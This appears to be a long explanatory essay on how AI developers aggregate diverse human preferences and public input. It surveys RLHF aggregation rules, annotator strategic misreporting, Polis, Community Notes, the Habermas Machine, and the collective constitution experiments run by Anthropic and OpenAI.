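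Pooled comparisons can also fail to reveal a compromise. Suppose half of a population gets utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 from replies A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, 0.5 and 1. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that every pair then splits evenly, so the pooled data can't identify B as the compromise. If the developer records each annotator's group and learns the groups' rewards separately, B scores highest on both the geometric mean and the minimum. Alternatively, the developer can ask each annotator more questions. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer with one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly split one, but two per person can be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

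### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum rule to groups of annotators. The method requires the number of groups in advance, but not who belongs to each. It starts with one reward model per group, then alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains her choices and retraining each reward model on its annotators' data. The language model then trains in small steps, each raising the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

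The test used Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters, and annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups of annotators were the same size, an ordinary reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the other, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, as judged by GPT-4 from each group's point of view.

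| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The middle row is a fairer comparison than the last row, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin model on equal groups. In the middle row, the second group gains eight points, but with two other pairs of groups it gained only two or three. They used 50 test prompts, so differences that small could easily be chance.

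In principle, the method produces the model that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. But it also gives a great deal of power to any group that is hard to please, however small. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing goals makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries

Other methods use only comparisons. Ge and colleagues, who showed that ordinary training can overrule a unanimous preference, also proposed a rule that avoids this. It ranks responses from the top down. For each place, it goes through the remaining responses, starting with the one that beats the most others by majority, and picks the first that a linear reward model could put there without contradicting any unanimous preference.

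This guarantees that the result respects unanimous preferences, and majority preferences too if they don't form a circle. In the earlier example with replies P, Q, R and S, it would correctly put S above R. But it would do so by adopting the 60% group's entire ranking, so the other 40% would lose every disputed pair. The rule also assumes that a linear model can represent each annotator's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that a developer can't check this assumption without complete rankings, and that the rule returns nothing if no linear model fits all the unanimous preferences.

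A maximal lottery handles circular majorities by giving each reply a probability instead of a rank. No other mixture of replies beats the resulting mixture on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 annotators above, A gets a probability of 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against any single reply, this mixture's expected wins and losses cancel out. C gets the smallest probability even though it wins the Borda count.

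If one reply beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it, so people who are consistently in the minority still never get the reply they prefer. Adding exact copies of a reply doesn't affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself, and several newer training methods use the same approach. Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case distortion when each person makes one comparison.

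### Giving each view its share

Some researchers want a minority to get its way in proportion to its size. Hollender and Kraiczy cite a 2025 proposal for this by Kim and colleagues. The simplest proportional rule is a random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random for each question and returns that annotator's favourite reply. If 60% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, this rule returns A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The Borda count always returns B, and a maximal lottery always returns A. Under random dictatorship, as with distributional pluralism, users often get a reply meant for someone else.

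A developer can also keep several reward models and weight them so that, for any two replies, the models that rank the first one higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. Halpern's group calls this pairwise calibration. In the example, giving a weight of 0.6 to a model that ranks the replies A, B, C and 0.4 to one that ranks them B, C, A would match every comparison exactly. A single Bradley-Terry model would wrongly predict that most people prefer B to A.

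The method doesn't need to sort annotators into groups first. The chatbot can show several replies, pick the reward model that suits a particular user, or sample from the whole set of reward models. But even if the reward models match the annotators' comparisons, they may not describe real groups. For example, every pair of replies splits evenly if half the population ranks them A, B, C and half C, B, A, but also if half ranks them B, A, C and half C, A, B.

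### Discounting near-copies

Clone-robust methods stop a reply from gaining influence just because the candidate set contains many versions of it. In the same 60–40 example, the Borda count picks B when there is one version of each reply, but A when there are four wordings of A, four of B and one of C.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that places replies on a map, with similar replies close together. Each reply's weight is the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other candidate, so four similar wordings split one region. If A, B and C occupy regions of equal size, B wins again. The method provably keeps the scores stable when someone adds a near-copy, as long as people's preferences change smoothly across the map.

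Someone still has to decide which phrases count as similar. "May your faith comfort you" and "May God comfort you" could be judged similar, although a Buddhist might welcome the first but not the second.

### What does it cost to enforce an axiom?

Social choice theorists call requirements such as respecting unanimous preferences axioms. In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues measured how much a linear reward model's scores must change to satisfy them. Suppose three replies have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear model can rank them in ascending or descending order but can't put the middle one first. Adding slightly more than 1 to that reply's score would put it first. Nasipuri and colleagues call these additions slack and look for the smallest total that satisfies the axioms.

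Slack doesn't help with new responses, because nobody has calculated it for them. So they also designed a version that keeps the linear part as accurate as possible without slack. They tested this version on 500 debates in which five people had each ranked four AI-written statements. The table shows how many preferences the linear part contradicted.

| Preferences contradicted | Bradley-Terry | New method |
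|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The total rate of contradictions fell by 16 percentage points, a drop of over 90%. The new method was also faster to fit. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted contradictions in the same rankings they used to fit the model, so the figures don't show whether the model would match people's preferences about new statements.

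Hollender and Kraiczy's approach instead requires work on the data. They prove that linear models respect unanimity under idealised conditions. To approach those conditions, a developer can rescale the differences between compared replies to an equal size, but may need to reweight the data or collect more so that the differences cover every direction evenly.

They also doubt that respecting every majority is a good goal. If 51% of people favour one set of priorities and 49% favour another, the majority axiom requires the model to follow the 51% completely, and to switch completely if a few people change their minds. Many developers would reasonably prefer a compromise.

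### Setting a floor

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit harm without focusing entirely on the worst-off. It summarises a model by its impact, a list of how much more or less of each feature people get than if the model chose between replies at random. If a model provides 0.2 more warmth and 0.1 less advice, someone who values warmth at 3 and advice at 1 gains 0.5, while someone who values warmth at 1 and advice at 3 loses 0.1.

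Because each person's gain is a weighted sum, finding the best model is a linear optimisation problem, and a developer can add a minimum gain for each person as a constraint. In the earlier example, response 1 gives the two groups utilities of 9 and 1, and response 2 gives them 4 each. If the second group must get at least 2 on average, the best model gives response 1 two-thirds of the time, for an average utility of 4.67, compared with 5 without the floor. The floor has the same effect as counting the second group's utility 5/3 times as much as the first's. Raising the floor as high as possible gives the minimum rule.

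Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated preferences for 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Maximising average utility and ordinary RLHF both left some annotators worse off than random choices would. Setting a floor on each annotator's utility prevented this, but the average fell as the floor rose, mostly because meeting the preferences of a small number of annotators greatly reduced everyone else's utility. The results depend on summarising each reply with 15 features, and the method can't protect anyone from a harm those features leave out.

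### When does it pay to exaggerate?

All these rules assume that annotators answer honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wanted. The median is 6 either way, so she has no reason to lie if the median is used.

Rules that protect the worst-off can be easier to manipulate. In the example where response 1 gives the two groups utilities of 9 and 1 and response 2 gives each group 4, the minimum rule chooses response 2. But if the first group falsely reports a utility of 0 for response 2, the rule chooses response 1, because its minimum is 1 and response 2's is now 0. The same lie also makes the geometric mean favor response 1.

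Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every reasonable voting rule for choosing one winner from three or more options, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. People may have less incentive to lie if they don't know the rule or how others will vote, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance. A developer loses this protection if it publishes its method and invites the public to take part.

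Researchers have proposed several defences:

- **Medians.** *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a separate reward model for each annotator and combines them using medians, which makes lying approximately pointless.
- **Charges.** *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) charges annotators for any loss that their answers impose on others. This makes honesty the best policy, but it would be hard to explain to volunteers.
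- **Changing weights.** *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) gives annotators more or less weight over time according to how accurate their feedback proves to be. On questions of value, this risks treating an honest minority as inaccurate, as Dawid and Skene's method does.
- **Votes without intensity.** Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators can't gain by lying if the developer settles each question by a vote that records only which side they are on. A random dictatorship has the same property.

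Ignoring the intensity of people's preferences can greatly reduce average utility. If 99 people each prefer one reply by 1 unit and one person prefers the other by 1,000, a random dictatorship nearly always gives the first reply, although the second has much higher average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit in the worst case, but it was modest in the four real datasets they examined, which covered chatbot replies, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems.

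### Tests on language models

Bakker and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, the largest in these studies, to write statements that small groups of British people could agree on. They used different welfare functions to choose among 16 candidate statements and had people rate the chosen ones. Neither the average agreement nor the lowest differed reliably between the functions. This may be because the candidates were all attempts at consensus, so it mattered little which one was chosen.

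Tests on smaller models suggest that training directly to raise the worst-served group's score isn't always the best way to raise it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) got its fairest results by adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model had served that group so far. It used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and multiple-choice survey questions, on which different groups may be unusually easy to satisfy together. *APPA* (2026) tried a similar approach on three models, and the worst-served group consistently scored higher than when training targeted the lowest score directly.

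The guarantees for Ge and colleagues' Copeland-based rule and for the clone-robust weights are theorems about simplified models, as are Zhong and colleagues' bounds for the average, geometric mean and minimum. Both Nasipuri and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues used real human choices, but they fitted linear formulas to numerical summaries of the text and did not train a chatbot with the results.

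## How can people who disagree find statements they share?

Voting rules and welfare functions pick a winner from existing replies. In other methods, people put their views into words, and the goal is to find statements that people on different sides accept. Believers and atheists who would choose different replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" might still agree that a chatbot should ask the user what would help. A developer could write a statement like that into a model's constitution.

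### Polis

The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, open-source software that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used to consult the public. Anthropic has also used it to draft principles for a model. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the records of 119 Polis conversations, which work as follows:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements, typically about 23.
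2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but can't reply to anyone else's.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place each participant on a flat map, so people who vote alike end up close together.
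4. A method called k-means sorts the map into opinion groups. It starts with a few centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. The software gives each statement a score for group-aware consensus by multiplying the rates of agreement in each group.

Suppose the software finds two groups, one mostly of non-believers with 70% of the participants and one mostly of believers with 30%.

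| Statement | Non-believers who agree | Believers who agree | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave religion out unless the user mentions it." | 0.95 | 0.45 | 80% | 0.43 |
| "Ask the user what would help." | 0.78 | 0.78 | 78% | 0.61 |

A simple count favours the statement about religion. Group-aware consensus favours asking the user, because most believers did not agree with the other statement.

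The score doesn't depend on the size of each group. It ranks statements in the same order as a geometric mean that counts each group as one person, so a group with 3% of the participants can lower a statement's score as much as a group with 30%.

The ranking also depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose statement A has an agreement rate of 0.9 among non-believers and 0.6 among believers, and statement B has a rate of 0.72 in both groups. Multiplying the rates gives A a score of 0.54 and B a score of 0.52, so A ranks first. If the software splits the believers into two groups with the same agreement rates as before, A's score falls to 0.32 and B's to 0.37, so B ranks first even though no votes have changed.

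The number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis looks for between two and five groups, and it reported two in about three-quarters of the conversations. It updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, 42 of 112 conversations had a different number of groups, usually a higher one. The new numbers aren't necessarily better, but an organiser should be wary of announcing that the public "has two camps".

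Most of the table is also empty, because a typical conversation has 128 statements and each participant votes on about 33 of them. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, then applies PCA, which is a poor fit for yes-or-no data. A participant's place on the map therefore depends partly on the filled-in averages.

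Finally, the software influences which statements people see, because it picks the next one at random but gives more weight to those that earlier voters accepted. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted is 121 times as likely to appear as one that everyone rejected, if they are otherwise alike. A bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. The formula also favours new statements and those that separate the groups. Even so, a statement that its first few readers dislike may rarely be shown to anyone else, including people who would have supported it.

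### Community Notes

Researchers use the term "bridging" for methods that reward agreement across a divide. *Bridging Systems* (2023) applies the term to both social media and public consultation. The largest example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write notes about posts that may mislead, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

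Community Notes doesn't sort people into groups. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* with a formula:

rating = μ + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub> × *f*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*<sub>*u*</sub> is how generous the rater is, and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is how helpful the note is. The last term is large when the rater and the note share a viewpoint. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, inferring viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without any labels for left or right. X shows a note publicly if *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is at least 0.40 (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026).

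As a simplified example, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and *f*<sub>*u*</sub> is 1 for left-wing raters and −1 for right-wing ones. If 90% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters find a note helpful, the best fit is an *i*<sub>*n*</sub> of 0.3 and an *f*<sub>*n*</sub> of 0.4, so the note stays hidden. If 70% of each side find another note helpful, its *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is 0.5 and X shows it. The outcomes are the same even if nine in ten raters are left-wing, although the hidden note would then have 82% support overall and the published one 70%.

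The real system is more cautious because it penalises large values of *i*<sub>*n*</sub> more than large values of *f*<sub>*n*</sub>, which pushes it to attribute support to shared viewpoint where it can. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that a new note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. This protects against a few friends promoting a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

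Adding the terms lets strong support on one side offset weak support on the other more than multiplying rates of agreement does. In the simplified example, a note that 100% of one side and 30% of the other find helpful has an *i*<sub>*n*</sub> of 0.45, enough for publication. A note that 65% of each side find helpful has the same *i*<sub>*n*</sub>. Group-aware consensus would give the two notes different scores, 0.30 and 0.42.

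X also gives each person only one number for viewpoint, to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If that number mostly reflects party politics, a note could win support from both left and right even though believers and atheists within each party disagree about it. A developer who used the method for questions about grief would need to check which divide the number reflects.

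The same mathematics works for statements of value if people vote "agree" instead of "helpful". *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes applying it to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, along with a simpler rule that ranks each statement by the rate of agreement in the group that agrees with it least.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find common ground in statements that participants or organisers have already written. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts new statements for a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people discussing British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

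Each participant privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. A voting rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote then combines the predicted rankings. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.

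The machine builds on the consensus model by Bakker and colleagues, but it uses a simulated election based on rankings instead of welfare functions, so it doesn't have to compare how strongly different people feel. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed.

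The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to mediate, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This advantage was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who could not revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

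After participants criticized a statement, they preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time in three sets of groups. In a separate experiment, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it had not, so the preference wasn't just due to seeing the revision later.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. The average rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person doing so in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

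Reading other people's opinions without a mediator produced no such change. But in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement, their views converged similarly. This suggests that the procedure reduces division, whoever writes the statement.

Less division can mean that the minority gave in. Tessler and colleagues checked this by measuring where each text fell between the "agree" and "disagree" sides of a question. Minorities averaged 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the statements still reflected their views. People's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

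The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the British population, in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weeks. Agreement within groups rose as before. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

There seems to be no independent replication yet. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The study did not show participants an AI mediator's work, so they might change their minds after trying one. But people who stay away can't influence the statement, and a group without them may agree more easily.

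Other critics object to the design. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls it a very controlled form of deliberation, because participants never talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

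Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face, though it may also make people more candid. They also warn that the simulated election will in effect miscount some people's votes if the reward model predicts their preferences less accurately, perhaps because they write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

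### Generative social choice

A single statement may not suit a group that remains divided. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a short list of statements that represents each sizeable subgroup. If 100 people get a list of five statements, every 20 people who share a view have a claim to one. If 60 of them are non-believers and 40 are believers, and each side agrees among itself, the non-believers would get three statements and the believers two.

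One procedure looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to a list, sets aside the 20 people who like it best, and repeats the search with everyone left. A language model writes the candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the list would provably satisfy a fairness condition. There would be no missing statement that 20 people would all rate at, say, 5 or higher when each of them had been matched with a statement they rated below 5. This guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones that nobody has written, but it doesn't protect a group of 15 unless the list is longer.

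In a trial on abortion policy, 100 Americans answered open questions, and GPT-4o produced five statements from their answers. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. Another 100 Americans then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

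Much of this success probably came from offering five statements. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same answers, 78 people gave theirs one of the top two ratings. The two lists differed more on fairness. The researchers found nine people who all preferred the same statement from the researchers' list to their own statement from the simple list, and five who did so in the other direction. Both groups are well below the 20 people needed to break the condition, although the researchers could check only the ten statements they had.

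In a follow-up to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the views look equally common. Under the new rule, the majority view would get about 90 words out of 100 words in total. The rule also tolerates some errors by the language model, though its guarantees weaken as the errors grow. Their system scored higher than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality, using data from drug reviews and a Polis conversation.

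A list like this could help a developer who wants Overton pluralism, since it shows which views a reply should cover and roughly how common each is. It is less useful when the model has to choose one action, such as complying with a request or refusing it.

### Moral graph elicitation

People who disagree about policies may agree more about the values behind them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. By this definition, "pro-life" is an ideological commitment rather than a value, and "freedom" is too abstract to guide a chatbot.

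In their method, a chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should respond to a particular message and writes the answer on a "values card". One message comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The question on one participant's card is whether the model can encourage her to choose for herself without imposing another agenda. On another card, it is whether the model can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

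Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for someone in that situation. Each judgement adds an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, and together the arrows form a "moral graph". A model could look up the situation and follow the arrows to the values that participants considered wisest. The situation matters because helping someone find an elder to talk to might be wise if they are a frightened teenager but patronising if they are a doctor.

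The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose in the graph, although nobody had labelled them as experts.

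These results show that people liked the process, but not that they would like a chatbot trained on the graph, because Klingefjord and colleagues left the training for later work. Developers also still have to count votes when they ask people which value is wiser. If 60% of participants think that patience is wiser than prayer for a grieving user and 40% think the opposite, the developer has to decide what to do about the 40%.

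### Does agreement depend on vagueness?

The easiest way to write a statement that everyone accepts is to make it vague. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the statements from Anthropic's Polis exercise included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing." People with different ideas of what is right can all agree with the second statement.

Group-aware consensus does not prevent this. Suppose 95% of believers and 95% of non-believers agree that "a chatbot should respond to grief with compassion". The statement scores 0.90, far above either statement in the Polis example. But the secular reply and the spiritual reply are both compassionate, so a model could not use this principle to choose between them.

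Polis conversations may have this problem. In Gelauff's data, a majority agreed with 84% of participants' statements, compared with 70% of organisers' opening statements. Participants may write agreeable statements because Polis shows them so many, but the cause can't be established from this data, and a popular statement isn't necessarily vague.

Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those by human mediators, which is some evidence that people can agree on a statement without making it vague. But the groups had only about five people each. Tessler and colleagues warn that with much larger groups, the same method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest working in stages, by splitting 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, having each group agree on a statement, and then using the machine to look for common ground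 among those statements. They have not shown that this avoids the problem, and each stage could remove more detail.

Fish and colleagues show how a rule for choosing statements can favor vague ones. Suppose two people need a list of two statements. Each has a specific statement that she values at 3 and the other person values at 0. There are also two vague statements that both people value at 2. A rule that adds up the values of all the statements on the list picks the vague pair, which gives each person 4, over the specific pair, which gives each person 3. Their own rule matches each person with one statement and counts only its value. Because the two people can be matched with different statements, it picks the specific pair, which gives each person 3 instead of 2.

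*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that agreement means more when the issue matters to the participants. By this standard, "The AI should be fun" would rank lower, but the statement about compassion probably would not, because people care a great deal about compassion.

A list of the highest-scoring statements leaves out whatever divides people, which is a related criticism of these methods, but organisers can also use the divisive statements. The Taiwanese consultation project vTaiwan used Polis for a discussion of AI regulation and found five opinion groups. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), the organisers used the most divisive statements as the agenda for later meetings, where participants discussed them and voted again. Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on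 Y", which everyone can endorse as an accurate description.

These are good answers if the aim is to understand a public or prepare it for a debate. A developer also has to decide how the model will behave on Y. A simple check would be to show people who endorsed a statement two actual replies and ask which one follows it. If believers choose the spiritual reply to the grieving user and non-believers choose the secular one, the statement is too vague to train a model on. This could easily happen, since the general principles people gave in Kirk and colleagues' study poorly predicted what they liked in actual responses.

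## What happened when developers used public input?

A statement that nearly everyone accepts, such as "Ask the user what would help", has no effect until a developer adds it to the document that guides a model. Two developers have done this with public input, Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises public consultations about AI. In both cases, staff made choices at almost every step of turning the public's input into guidance for the model.

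### How 1,127 statements became a constitution

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles collected from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the company's records didn't allow it. They turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

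Participants used Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The team wrote 21 opening statements as examples and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

The team then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements too garbled to understand, which was uncontroversial. Removing statements they considered irrelevant took more judgement. For example, they cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was sensible for a chatbot in 2023, but models that work as agents can now send emails, so the same statement would be relevant today.

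To choose among the 275 statements, the team ranked them by group-aware consensus, a score calculated by multiplying together the agreement rates in each opinion group. Polis had found two groups, one about twice as large as the other. Nothing in the data showed how many statements to keep, so the team based the amount on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and went down the public's list until they had 95 there too, which set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They did this because their training method worked with a document of that length and they didn't want to risk changing it.

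The cut-off excluded more than half of the statements, as the median score was 0.70. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74 and passes, but one that 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller group agree with scores 0.71 and fails, even though about 88% of all participants agree with it.

Next, three people merged statements from the public that made the same point, so that an idea would not count several times because several people had typed it. Repeating an idea in a constitution gives it more influence on training. Anthropic's own constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. However, an idea that many people think of independently arguably deserves extra weight. The team considered weighting principles by their consensus scores, but counted them all equally.

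Finally, the team turned each statement into an instruction for the model that compares responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the public had no influence on that part of the training. Both also learned from the same set of harmful prompts, and some of the public's principles were rarely relevant to those prompts. For example, a principle about adapting to people with disabilities will rarely help in choosing between two replies to a request for help with a crime. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better.

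They also left conflicts between principles to the model. Under the public's constitution, the model should choose the friendliest response and also one that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". For the user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", the first principle might favour the spiritual reply and the second the secular one. Participants had no chance to decide which principle should take priority.

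### What changed in the model

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, by the team's count. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid.

The two models performed almost identically on standard tests.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
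|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons by human raters. A gap of 22 points means raters would pick the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues label the last row "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, so it is unclear which model did better. If the text is right, the public's model was slightly worse. They describe the difference as only just statistically significant, and it is small either way.

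The clearest improvement was on a test of social bias called BBQ, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. For instance, the model might read about a young man and an old man and then be asked which of them is forgetful. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including age and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility.

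This result is encouraging, but the team trained only one model on each constitution, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. Some of the drop in bias could also come from a general reluctance to commit to an answer. A model can do well on these questions by declining to guess, and the public's model had become more likely to decline questions of opinion.

The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. When asked about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, the public's model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the other answered that judging the shopper would not be constructive. Two of the researchers wrote prompts like these after reading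 both constitutions, to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

### Why the public's model resembled the public less

The researchers gave both models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and measured how closely the answers matched those of different political groups. The public's model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model for every group, from very conservative to very liberal, but its balance between the groups was not measurably different.

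Huang and colleagues believe the cause was that the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, while people who fill in surveys usually give one. The model probably declined more often because its constitution stressed impartiality.

A simplified example shows why declining to answer lowers the score for every group at once. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 30% of liberals answer "yes" to a question, and the rest answer "no". A model that says "yes" 45% of the time and "no" 55% of the time overlaps with each group's answers by 85%. If the model now declines to answer 5% of the time and keeps the same ratio of "yes" to "no", its overlap falls to about 83% with conservatives and 82% with liberals, even though it hasn't moved towards either side.

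So the model may have become less like the participants because it followed their request for a chatbot that doesn't take sides. The test measured whether it took the same sides as they did. That score would be a good measure of how well a model simulates the American public, but it is a poor measure of how well a model follows the public's wishes about chatbots, since a committed Democrat or a devout Christian may still want a neutral chatbot.

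### How OpenAI compared the public with its Model Spec

OpenAI had worked with public input before its 2025 study. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, an earlier consultation about which AI risks mattered most to people, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which did not commit it to acting on the results. It later set up a Collective Alignment team to build a process for bringing public input into its model training. By early 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

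The 2025 study, which also produced the data for CoVal, began with responses instead of principles. It had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without having to read the Model Spec. Ranking responses avoids much of the vagueness that was a problem in Anthropic's exercise.

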